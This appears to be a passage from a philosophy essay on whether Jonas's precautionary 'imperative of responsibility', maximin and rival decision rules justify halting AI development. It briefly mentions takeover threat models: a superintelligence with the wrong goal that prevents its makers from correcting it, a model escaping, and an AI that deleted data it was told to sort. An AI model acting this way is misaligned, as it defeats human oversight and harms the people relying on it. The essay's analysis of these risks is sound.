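The same arithmetic shows how far Rendall has moved from Jonas. If the homeowner gave the pessimist only 30 per cent of her trust, the expected payout would be $185 and she should keep her money. By Rendall's account, Jonas wanted people to follow the bad forecast in apocalyptic matters even if the reasons for hope were better. Rendall can justify that only when the loss is large enough to make up for the weaker evidence. Human extinction will usually be a large enough loss, but he has to check that it is.

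In another of Rendall's examples, a doctor is treating a patient with moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it. The other has a 90 per cent chance of clearing it up and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. Rendall argues that the doctor should prescribe the safe drug, even though the dangerous one would probably produce the best outcome. He is surely right about acne, but if the patient had a cancer that would otherwise kill him within a year, the dangerous drug would be the better choice. The example therefore supports caution about AI only if life without it is tolerable, as Jonas assumed.

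### A rule of thumb that a consequentialist can accept

People usually understand the imperative of responsibility as a rival to cost-benefit analysis. Rendall cites two German philosophers who wrote about Jonas, Horst Gronke and Micha Werner, on this point. Gronke called his 1994 essay a defence of the imperative against its liberal critics, its conservative admirers and Jonas himself. Rendall's defence also goes partly against Jonas, because it justifies the rule by consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences.

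Consequentialists have long recognised that people often do better by following a good rule than by trying to work out the best action every time. A driver who decides each evening whether she is sober enough to drive will eventually get it wrong, so she does better never to drive after drinking. Rendall thinks Jonas's rule works the same way. Citing Werner, he says that a cost-benefit calculation in every case would be neither practical nor necessary. He would rule out apocalyptic gambles so that nobody takes them lightly. He points out that Jonas himself called the priority of the prophecy of doom a "pragmatic rule", based on the size of the stakes and how poor our predictions are.

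This defence makes the rule acceptable to people who reject Jonas's metaphysics, provided that they give full weight to harms that would leave future people worse off than we are. But it allows exceptions. Suppose a project would save a million lives and had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. That chance amounts to eight expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, plus about 10,000 more if ten trillion people would otherwise live in the future. A consequentialist who trusted these figures would approve the project, but Jonas would not. Rendall can reply that officials rarely have figures they can trust, and that people who stand to gain from a project tend to underestimate its risks. These are good reasons for a strict rule, but not for one that holds regardless of the evidence.

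Some defenders of precaution do not want to multiply the size of a possible catastrophe by its probability. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the German government asked an ethics commission for advice on the country's energy supply. The commission argued that putting the size of the catastrophe first is no less rational than multiplying. It also wanted an informed public, not only experts, to judge which risks were acceptable. The commission's position is closer to Jonas's than Rendall's is, but anyone who ignores probability altogether faces the hamburger problem again, since nearly everything could conceivably end in catastrophe.

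### When acting is riskier than abstaining

Rendall admits that almost any action could in principle cause a catastrophe, but he replies that in most cases we have no more reason to expect one from acting than from abstaining. A new railway line might bring together the parents of a future tyrant, but so might the decision not to build it. These possibilities roughly cancel out, so the government can decide about the railway on ordinary grounds.

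The possibilities do not cancel out for climate change, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good theoretical and empirical reasons to think that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Rendall puts nuclear war and a small number of other threats in the same class. Citing Werner again, he says the rule must stay limited to a few apocalyptic risks to avoid paralysis and paranoia.

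This gives "well-grounded" a more definite meaning than Jonas did. A forecast qualifies if there is a known way for the disaster to happen and good reason to think that one option makes it more likely than another. Rendall does not discuss AI, but his test applies to it. The forecast that people will lose control of a superintelligence describes a mechanism, because a system that pursued the wrong goal and was far more capable than its makers could prevent them from correcting it. But the forecast has nothing like the long record of measurements behind climate science, so it is weaker than the forecast of dangerous warming, though much stronger than a bare possibility.

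In some intermediate cases, there is only a hunch that one option is slightly more dangerous. Rendall adapts an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television signals attract visitors from outer space. The visitors might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat, and the two probabilities are very unlikely to be exactly equal. The example raises the question of whether someone who judged, very tentatively, that destruction was more likely should refrain from broadcasting *The Simpsons* for that reason.

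Rendall takes the question seriously. He notes that the physicist Arthur Compton reasonably took into account a chance of about three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and he suggests that television seems safe partly because we are used to it. His position is consistent, but it weakens his defence. If vague hunches about extinction can decide whether to broadcast a cartoon, they can decide almost anything, and officials are back in Nordhaus's sea of anxiety. He would do better to require a known mechanism, as he does for climate change.

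He also concedes that the rule will restrict more if technology produces a larger number of apocalyptic threats. He does not count this against the rule, because in a world full of such threats only extreme caution would be reasonable. He cites an estimate from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of going extinct in each century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years.

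### The essence of humanity

So far the reply has dealt only with humanity's existence, but Jonas also forbids gambling with humanity's essence. In a passage that Gabriel (2018) reprints in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 2*, Jonas concludes that an ethics that guards both must go beyond prudence and become an ethics of reverence. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but people disagree about what belongs to humanity's essence, and the more it includes, the more decisions fall under the rule.

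Several readings would make the rule very wide. According to an account in Nielsen-Sikora and Gordon's collection, the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel thought Jonas wanted to preserve both the human species and the cultural conventions and institutions that are, for now, irreplaceable. Petr Frantik, another contributor, asks whether ageing and death are parts of the human condition without which human life would be unthinkable. If they are, the rule might forbid a drug that stopped ageing. Jonas also believed that the promise of modern technology had turned into a threat and that the two were now inseparable. He was following Heidegger, who feared that technology makes people see everything, including one another, as raw material. On that view, almost any large technical project might threaten the essence of humanity.

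The heuristics of fear makes the problem worse, because each new dystopia can add to the list of things considered essential and the method has no way to remove any. A parent who imagines children confiding only in machines may conclude that friendship between humans is essential. A judge who imagines automated courts may conclude the same about judgment by one's peers.

The rule leads to paralysis again if the list of what is essential to humanity is long enough. Opponents of an AI tutor could say that it will destroy the ability to think for oneself. Its supporters could say that banning such machines would stifle curiosity and invention, which are just as essential. A worldwide halt in AI development might require governments to watch laboratories and private computers closely enough to damage self-government. If all of these count as threats to the essence of humanity, the rule forbids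 the tutor, the ban and the halt.

Some of what Jonas wrote supports a narrower reading. Late in life he wrote that he would accept even tyranny if it was the only alternative to humanity's ruin, because the capacity for freedom belongs to the essence of human beings, and a tyrant can banish it from public life for a time but cannot extinguish it. Losing particular freedoms is therefore not a loss of essence, but the lasting destruction of a basic human capacity would be. Such a loss would resemble extinction in being both universal and irreversible. A technology that bred or trained the capacity for freedom out of all later generations would meet this standard, while an AI tutor that makes some pupils lazy would not.

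Buddeberg is not convinced by Jonas's confidence that tyranny will end, and asks who would end it and when. Her doubt matters for AI because a regime that no longer needed human soldiers or police might be much harder to overthrow than any earlier tyranny. Defenders of the narrow reading should therefore add permanent, worldwide oppression to the threats the rule covers, whether or not people would keep the biological capacity for freedom. The list would still be short, but these defenders would have to give up the wider concern for human institutions that Apel found in Jonas, or at least defend it by ordinary political argument rather than by the priority of the bad prognosis.

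### Catastrophe on both sides

Even a short list of threats does not help when both options carry the same threat, or threats of the same size. Sunstein's example of a country that gives up nuclear power and burns more coal looks like such a case. Rendall reports that Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and Rendall himself counts climate change. Reactors probably do not belong on the list, since even a very bad accident would not end humanity. If so, the rule favors keeping nuclear power because of climate change, but AI is a harder case.

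One argument for continuing to develop AI is that it might prevent a pandemic or a war that would otherwise destroy humanity. The debate usually sets a hope against a fear, but this argument sets one forecast of disaster against another. The forecast that a halt will lead to disaster also needs good grounds. Its supporters need evidence that the pandemic could kill everyone or nearly everyone, that AI would stop it, and that nothing less dangerous would. The last point is the hardest to establish, since a system built only to design vaccines might stop the pandemic without the general abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous. An advanced AI might also help someone create the pandemic.

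A stronger argument is that a halt by careful developers would leave the field to careless ones. Anyone who uses Jonas's rule to stop a careful company already accepts that such systems could destroy humanity, so they must also take the danger from its rival seriously. Jonas's ban on risking humanity's existence therefore seems to forbid the government both to let the careful company continue and to make it stop.

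Rendall's version at least shows that the government needs to know how stopping the careful company would affect its rival. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful company has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. The rival has a 5 per cent chance if it builds its own system, and there is an even chance that the rival will build one if the careful company stops. Stopping the careful company then leaves a risk of 2.5 per cent. If the careful company's lead would discourage the rival from building anything, letting the careful company continue carries a risk of only 1 per cent, and the government should let it. But if the rival is just as likely to build either way, letting the careful company continue raises the total risk to about 3.5 per cent, and the government should stop it.

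The decision therefore depends on whether the careful company's work holds the rival back or merely adds another dangerous system. Officials can settle that only with evidence about rivals, such as their resources, their plans and how they have reacted to earlier restraint. The priority of the bad prognosis does not help here, because it ranks fears above hopes but does not rank one fear above another. The evidence may also be too poor for even rough estimates. Rendall says a rational person must then use the best estimates she has, but two officials with different hunches could use his method and reach opposite decisions.

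When neither risk is clearly greater, the government can apply Jonas's argument about correction and prefer the option that it will still be able to reverse. That is usually a halt, since engineers can resume their work but nobody can undo an extinction. However, a badly designed halt could be as irreversible as the project it was meant to prevent if a careless rival uses the time to build a system that escapes control.

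The conflict would largely disappear if all the governments that host such developers agreed to stop them together and could check that the others had done so. Neither company would then build its system. The rule would be a clear guide for those governments, but it is much less clear for a single government that cannot persuade the others to join it.

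## Choosing by the worst case when the benefits are large

If all the governments that host AI developers jointly halted AI development, they would still give up whatever good the systems might have done. Decision theorists have long argued about maximin, a decision rule that allows such losses. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring both the possible benefits and how likely each outcome is.

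Ignoring probabilities is easiest to defend when no one can assign them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Under Knightian uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years' time as an example and contrasted it with roulette. Jon Elster observed that a political scientist could, if pressed, name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the number.

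Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what regulators should do in this position, and AI is one of his main examples. He calls the article's closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help", above all from decision theorists.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would have, and he thought they would choose by the worst case. He did not recommend maximin for general use. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and it works best when three conditions hold together:

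- The choosers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues that people should take precautions against the worst case when all these conditions hold. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome is less bad, and almost everyone would agree. Sunstein points out that A might be the better choice if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and B almost always led to the slap. The example is persuasive because the chooser knows nothing about the odds and the extra $50 hardly matters to her.

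Gardiner also requires the worst case to be realistic. Sunstein sees a puzzle here, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already given it a very low probability. The puzzle is not serious, because people can tell that some outcomes are absurd without being able to estimate how likely the rest are. Jonas relied on the same ability when he separated well-grounded forecasts from fantasies.

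Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein says that the crops now look like a badly dated example, as does nuclear power, to which Elster applied maximin in 1983. This should worry anyone who applies the principle to a new technology, since people may be able to picture its dangers long before they have seen its benefits. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, disputes that his principle matches our intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and finds better models in the varied safety practices of navigation.

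### Who cares little for a cure?

Of the conditions for choosing by the worst case, AI most clearly fails the one that requires caring little about further gains. Suppose the woman in Gardiner's example needs $100 tonight for medicine that will save her child, and $50 will buy none of it. She now cares a great deal about the difference, and she might reasonably risk the bullet. Critics of fear-first ethics think humanity's choice about AI is more like hers. According to Sunstein, people who eliminate AI's worst cases will also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

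A defender could read the condition as met whenever the gains are small next to the worst possible loss. Gardiner seems to read it this way for climate change when he says that stabilising emissions would cost a lot in absolute terms, but that the world economy could manage it, especially given what warming might cost. But almost any gain is small next to human extinction, so on this reading the condition would no longer rule anything out in the cases Jonas cared about. Sunstein does not accept this reading even for climate change, because he thinks a government that followed maximin there would raise energy prices enough to cause considerable unemployment and poverty.

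Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum holds for some of AI's benefits and fails for others. His chooser is one person with one minimum, whereas a government decides for millions of people whose minimums differ. A healthy, prosperous office worker may care little about a better AI assistant, but a patient who will die without a new drug has no tolerable minimum to fall back on. A halt that exempted narrow medical systems would therefore come closer to meeting the condition than a halt on everything.

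### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. One is that Gardiner's principle is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they obviously should, and they need no philosophical principle to see that. Sunstein largely accepts this objection. The dispute is over cases where precaution is expensive, and Rawls's conditions do not support maximin in those cases.

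Economists made a different objection to Rawls, that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin. For example, one option might offer a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, while another offers a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems mad. Sunstein rejects the objection because the example depends on probabilities, which people don't have under Knightian uncertainty. He grants that it has some force under bounded uncertainty, when people know only the range in which a probability lies. If they know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, maximin still requires them to eliminate it, almost regardless of what they must give up.

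Other economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies this to officials. New Yorkers may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work. They wouldn't if they thought an attack likely. Officials deciding about a dangerous technology must also choose. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. But he also wants them to justify their decisions in words, because he distrusts calculations that rest on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

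Sunstein replies that making choices does not require knowing the odds. His two Labradors make choices about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. An observer could calculate probabilities from those choices, but that does not mean the dogs know the odds. This seems right, because a choice can reveal how someone is betting without giving anyone a reason to trust the bet. Phillips-Robins is also right that the official has to bet somehow, so the official needs a way of choosing that does not depend on made-up numbers.

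The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give a range, for example that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent. He agrees that such uncertainty is rare, but he thinks that it does occur and that "we are living with some of" these cases. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer.

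Treating all the possibilities as equally likely would not help, because the probabilities would depend on how an official listed the possibilities. If she listed "extinction" and "no extinction", she would put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent. If she listed "extinction", "a lesser disaster" and "no disaster", she would put it at 33 per cent.

### Changing the numbers until the verdict flips

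Sunstein proposes that before officials use maximin, they ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

In his example, a cautious option pays either 10 or −5, and a bolder one pays either 15 or −6. Someone following maximin chooses the cautious option, because −5 is better than −6. But they give up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst, which is a poor exchange unless the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

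In the table, the bolder option's payoffs vary, while the cautious option's stay at 10 or −5. The last column gives the probability of the bad outcome above which the cautious option does better on average, assuming that probability is the same under both options.

| Bolder option pays | Gain given up by caution | Loss avoided by caution | Caution does better if the bad outcome is likelier than |
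|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or −6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 15 or −600 | 5 | 595 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 or −600 | 9,990 | 595 | 94% |

Maximin selects the cautious option in every case. An official who knew only that the bad outcome had a chance of between 1 and 60 per cent could do better by being cautious when the bolder option yields 15 or −600, and bold in the other two cases. Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning breakeven analysis and recommends it whenever uncertainty is bounded.

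With AI, the possible gain and loss are both enormous, so the verdict depends on their ratio. If extinction would be a thousand times as bad as the benefits would be good, a ban that removed the danger would be justified once the chance of extinction passed about 0.1 per cent. Hardly anyone who takes the danger seriously puts the chance lower than that. But a critic who thinks AI could abolish most disease may not accept the ratio. That disagreement is about values, so Knight's distinction doesn't settle it.

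### How far Sunstein moves towards Jonas

Sunstein concludes that no simple rule covers the hardest cases, which require judgment. But he thinks "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures" when the probability of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions ("so be it").

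In 2003, Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. He now accepts that people may make considerable sacrifices to guard against a disaster whose probability nobody knows, and that they may prefer to err on the side of caution. This brings him closer to Jonas, who asked officials to do much the same.

Sunstein and Jonas still disagree about benefits. Sunstein considers protective measures reasonable, while Jonas considers them a duty that no promised benefit can relax. Sunstein wants officials to look at the best cases too, since these may include miracles, and he warns that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. He imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser disasters that are quite likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing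 left for a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Jonas's requirement of a well-grounded forecast would shorten the list of catastrophes, but it would not determine when the society should stop spending on them.

The case for a halt also depends on whether it is prudent to wait for more evidence. Sunstein notes that evidence often turns uncertainty into measurable risk, which is a reason to put off a decision. For a regulator, though, putting off a decision about AI usually means letting developers continue. If the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, as Yudkowsky believes, the most important evidence would come too late to help. Regulators can learn from failures if they are likely to start small, and in that case Sunstein's conclusion gives less support to a halt.

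### The case for maximin in AI regulation

Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, has fewer doubts about applying maximin to AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for Lawfare, he thinks AI is a prime case for it, because AI's future is uncertain and most experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10 per cent or more. *AI Snake Oil*, written by computer scientists, had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact figures, and he sees no need to wait until AI's dangers are "quantified to the last decimal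 place".

Tokson also defends the experts' estimates. A forecaster can break the disaster into parts and find a precedent for each. The first part is whether machines will surpass people at everything, and they already do at chess and Go. The second is whether a more capable system would do what people want, and one AI system that was told to sort data quickly deleted all of it. The third is what happens to the less capable party, and species have died out 100 to 1,000 times faster since humans came to dominate the planet. The forecaster then multiplies the probabilities of the three parts. Probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 per cent, for example, would give 10 per cent.

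This defence undermines the argument for maximin. If forecasters can estimate a rough probability in this way, the uncertainty is not Knightian, and officials have no reason to ignore probabilities. They also have little need for maximin, because an ordinary calculation of expected losses would justify very expensive precautions against a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Maximin does not clearly support the laws Tokson wants, either. He welcomes California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction, though the governor vetoed it later that month. Such requirements might make a catastrophe less likely, but they would not rule one out, so the worst case would be extinction with or without the law. Strict maximin ranks two options equally if they have the same worst case. It would support only a halt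 that completely removed the danger, and Tokson does not propose one.

He concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it held back probably outweighed AI's harms, so his argument supports only the weak precautionary principle, which Sunstein has always accepted.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight, but not all of it

Someone can be more cautious than an ordinary calculation allows and still consider outcomes other than the worst. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops a rule that counts every outcome but lets people give extra weight to the worse ones. Her example is a student who values a successful career in music at 10, one in law at 1 and failure in either at 0. The student has a 10 per cent chance of success in music and a 99 per cent chance in law. On an ordinary calculation, music is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and law is worth 0.99, so she should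 choose music, which is slightly better.

A cautious student might instead weight success by the square of its probability. Music is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and law about 0.98, so she chooses law. She would still choose law if she valued success in music at 90, but at 100 she would choose music. A large enough benefit can therefore justify a gamble even for a very cautious person, which maximin never allows.

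Buchak adds that when we decide for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, we should give the worse outcomes as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. She uses this principle to support costly measures against climate change on behalf of future generations. It would also support strong precautions against AI because nobody can ask future people whether they accept the gamble, which is a reason Jonas would recognise. But for some patients alive today, the worse outcome is going without the new drug. We can ask these patients, and many might choose the gamble for themselves, but they could not choose it for everyone else.

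### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no precautionary rule can take benefits into account without contradicting other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the proof to criticise it. Peterson assumes only that people can sometimes judge one outcome more likely than another, not that they have exact probabilities. Under his precautionary rule, people should prefer the safer of two options when the other is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. He also assumes that a better chance of an ordinary benefit can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

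*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives a stronger version of the proof. To illustrate its main idea, suppose the company can build four versions of its cancer model, with chances of catastrophe of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent, and each riskier version would cure more people. Suppose also that a difference of three percentage points triggers the precautionary rule, but a difference of one point does not.

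1. The government prefers the 2 per cent version to the 1 per cent version, because the extra cures make up for the extra risk.
2. For the same reason, it prefers the 3 per cent version to the 2 per cent version, and the 4 per cent version to the 3 per cent version.
3. If its preferences are consistent, it must therefore prefer the 4 per cent version to the 1 per cent version.
4. But these differ by three points, so the precautionary rule requires it to prefer the 1 per cent version.

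The government can avoid this problem by limiting the total risk instead, but Stefánsson shows that this creates a different one. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and ten companies each want to release a model with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each model would pass if judged alone, but together they carry a risk of about 2 per cent. Regulators would therefore have to consider at once every model that anyone might ever submit, which Stefánsson thinks is impossible. They could perhaps set a limit for each decade and divide it among the models, but then a model's approval might depend on how many others had applied before it.

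Boyer-Kassem's best objection is that Peterson assumes ordinary benefits can compensate for a catastrophe, which a believer in precaution denies. Calling an outcome catastrophic means that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it, so Peterson's assumption leads to a contradiction. Jonas refused to put extinction and finite gains on one scale, so he would never have allowed the government to take the step from 1 to 2 per cent.

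Peterson's proof therefore leaves Jonas's own rule consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to soften the rule. Stefánsson thinks a ban on all such trade-offs is too implausible to discuss seriously. He points out that most people happily support AI research, even when they know it may risk catastrophe, because they expect safer roads and more accurate diagnoses. Jonas could answer that most people are wrong, but then he could not also say that his rule matches how sensible people already think about risk.

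### Can deep uncertainty rescue the rule?

Boyer-Kassem also argued that Peterson's proof does not cover the cases that matter most. Precaution is for situations in which people may be unable to say which outcome is likelier, or how the deaths of patients compare with damage to a whole society. Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction remains even when people cannot make these comparisons.

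Stewart does so by assuming much less. Peterson assumed that officials could rank all their options from best to worst. Stewart asks only which options are acceptable when people choose from a given set, so two options can both be acceptable even if nobody can say that one is better or that they are equally good. He also allows that the likelihoods of some outcomes can't be compared. The precautionary rule then says that when one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end in an equally bad catastrophe, the riskier option is not acceptable. The assumption about benefits is only that the riskier option is acceptable in at least one such pair. Stewart proves in a few lines that these two statements contradict each other.

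The result is stronger than Peterson's because it shows that a rule of this kind cannot allow a single exception, even under deep uncertainty. It is also less surprising, because Boyer-Kassem had already suspected that the conflict was this direct. The result does not weaken the position of a defender who never wanted exceptions.

Stewart's other theorem concerns a cruder rule, based only on how likely a catastrophe is. Under this rule, two AI projects that are equally likely to end in catastrophe are both acceptable, even if one is more likely to kill everyone and the other more likely to kill half of humanity. That conflicts with the obvious requirement to prefer the project whose likelier catastrophe is less bad. A defender of the rule can avoid the problem by using other considerations to break ties.

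Stewart then suggests keeping some precaution by applying it in a separate step. Paul Bartha and colleagues had proposed that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected benefits among the remaining options. Stewart reverses the order. People first keep every option that is best on at least one of the probability estimates they cannot reasonably exclude. From these options, they choose the one that does best on the estimate least favourable to it.

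Suppose credible estimates of the cancer model's chance of escaping range from 1 to 20 per cent. Success would be worth 100, an escape −1,000 and a ban 0. On the lowest estimate, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so release is better. On the highest, it has an expected value of 80 − 200 = −120, so the ban is better. Both options therefore pass the first step, and the government then chooses the ban because its lowest expected value is 0, compared with −120 for release.

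If success were worth 1,000, release would be worth 980 on the lowest estimate of the chance of escape and 600 on the highest. The ban would not be best on any estimate, so the government would discard it before applying precaution. Large enough benefits can therefore outweigh the worst case under Stewart's rule, though never under Jonas's. But if one more credible forecaster put the chance of escape at 60 per cent, release would be worth −200 on her estimate. The government could then no longer discard the ban, and would have to choose it. A single pessimist can decide the matter if nobody can reasonably exclude her forecast, however many optimists disagree.

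## The proactionary principle and the burden of proof

Stewart's rule puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to discredit the pessimist's forecast, while Max More would put it on the pessimist. Under his proactionary principle, the government has to justify a ban before the company has to prove that its model is safe. Sunstein complained that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, but More thinks it clearly directs policy against new technology, and that this is wrong.

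### From seven rules to ten

The principle came out of a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose members hoped that technology would free people from limits such as ageing. More set out seven rules in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft he opened to public comment. The first puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict the freedom to innovate, because he considers that freedom "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". More also wants officials to judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, treat dangers from technology on the same basis as dangers from nature, and estimate what people lose when a technology is abandoned. They should consider a restriction only if the harm is both fairly likely and severe, and the restriction should be in proportion to the harm.

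More revised the text twice in the following year. The 2004 draft placed demands only on people who propose restrictions. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), from July, also gives responsibilities to those who develop and deploy technologies. It tells decision makers to choose disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate, have review panels audit the forecasts, listen to everyone the decision may affect, and set a date to review the decision. In November More (2005) sent an "almost-final" version to the institute's mailing list. Its ten rules include a new one, which asks officials to respect the different weights people put on their values and, where feasible, to let them make their own trade-offs.

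The later versions are better procedures than the first, and an advocate of precaution could accept most of their provisions on experts and audits. But the burden of proof did not change. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because clear evidence would settle the case whoever had to produce it. Since the evidence about AI is inconclusive, More's first rule may affect decisions about AI more than the other nine combined.

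More supports it partly by appealing to the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. Precaution, he says, works like a preliminary injunction that nobody had to win in court. This is a fair complaint about a ban on pesticides, since a farm worker who falls ill can sue. But liability works only if a victim survives and a company can pay, and human extinction would leave neither. More also argues that wide use of the precautionary principle would have denied people chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. This argument has the same limit. Jonas's rule would have allowed all three, because none could have ended humanity.

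### Priority for what cannot be undone

More takes irreversible harm into account. When officials choose among protective measures, he tells them to put irreversible or persistent effects ahead of temporary ones, immediate threats ahead of distant ones, and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones. When Econlib (2007) recommended the principle as a lesson in opportunity cost, a reader commented that these priorities need the words "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal).

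With AI, other things are not equal. A hospital AI system that misreads X-rays is an immediate and proven threat that engineers can correct, while human extinction caused by a superintelligence is hypothetical, perhaps distant, and irreversible. More's priorities conflict here, and he doesn't rank them against each other.

Max More tells officials to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. This favours strong precautions against extinction, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it amounts to eight million expected deaths among the people now alive. He would let officials discount a harm that people could adapt to, but nobody can adapt to extinction. A follower of More who accepted the 10 per cent estimate that Tokson cites would have to take a halt seriously. Unlike Jonas, she would count the lost cures against a halt and reopen the decision later. She would also want evidence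 that the chance of extinction was significant, but More never says how large a chance must be to count as significant.

### Risk as part of being human

The sociologist Steve Fuller gives the principle a different basis. He wrote *The Proactionary Imperative* with Veronika Lipinska, and summarises the outlook in Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*. While Max More wants officials to weigh risks fairly, Fuller's proactionaries believe that calculated risk-taking is essential to progress, and that the capacity for progress defines humans as a species. Fuller contrasts promoting people with protecting them, which welfare states see as their main job. He says today's ethics boards would seriously object to much of the laboratory research done on humans before about 1980.

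This argument uses Jonas's concern for the essence of humanity against him. If taking risks belongs to that essence, a permanent ban on a promising technology damages what Jonas wanted to protect. But even on this view some gambles are self-defeating, because an extinct species can't take risks. Fuller himself admits that the proactionaries may overstate their case.

His view is strongest when people accept a danger for themselves, as in his practical example. He describes a plan for research ships outside territorial waters, where vetted volunteers would contract to take part in experiments that ordinary institutions would reject. Jonas objected to gambling with humanity because nobody could get everyone's consent, and the volunteers' consent does not answer that objection if an experiment could harm people on shore.

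Fuller also distrusts long-range forecasts. He jokes that if a model predicts the end of the world in fifty years, scientists will have dropped it within twenty-five. He may well be right, but the replacement model could be more alarming, and forecasts of AI's benefits are no more likely to last.

### The innovation principle and AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has made a similar case about AI. In its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and his co-author recommend an "innovation principle". They argue that most innovations help society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and add rules only where markets, courts and existing laws will not be enough.

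Their main target is the rule that treats a technology as "guilty until proven innocent". Many of their examples are persuasive. A New York taxi association asked for a fifty-year ban on self-driving cars because it feared for its members' jobs. Campaigners warned that radio chips would turn passports into "terrorist beacons", but the chips now speed up passport checks. Jonas would not have objected to either technology.

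In its 2019 paper, ITIF conceded that precaution makes sense for nuclear power "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". Its case for treating AI differently therefore depends on AI not carrying the same risk of catastrophe. ITIF hardly argued for this. It called Elon Musk's warnings nonsense and quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build a murderous AI as to build a space station from Lego by accident.

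Castro, now ITIF's president, has since argued the point more fully in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). The paper is a reply to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Castro says that no such number has an empirical basis, because no AI has ever done anything like it. He adds that the disaster would require a chain of events in which an AI became vastly more capable, came into conflict with human interests, gained autonomy and resources, and got past every remaining obstacle after people failed to contain it. He grants that researchers have demonstrated pieces of this chain in controlled settings.

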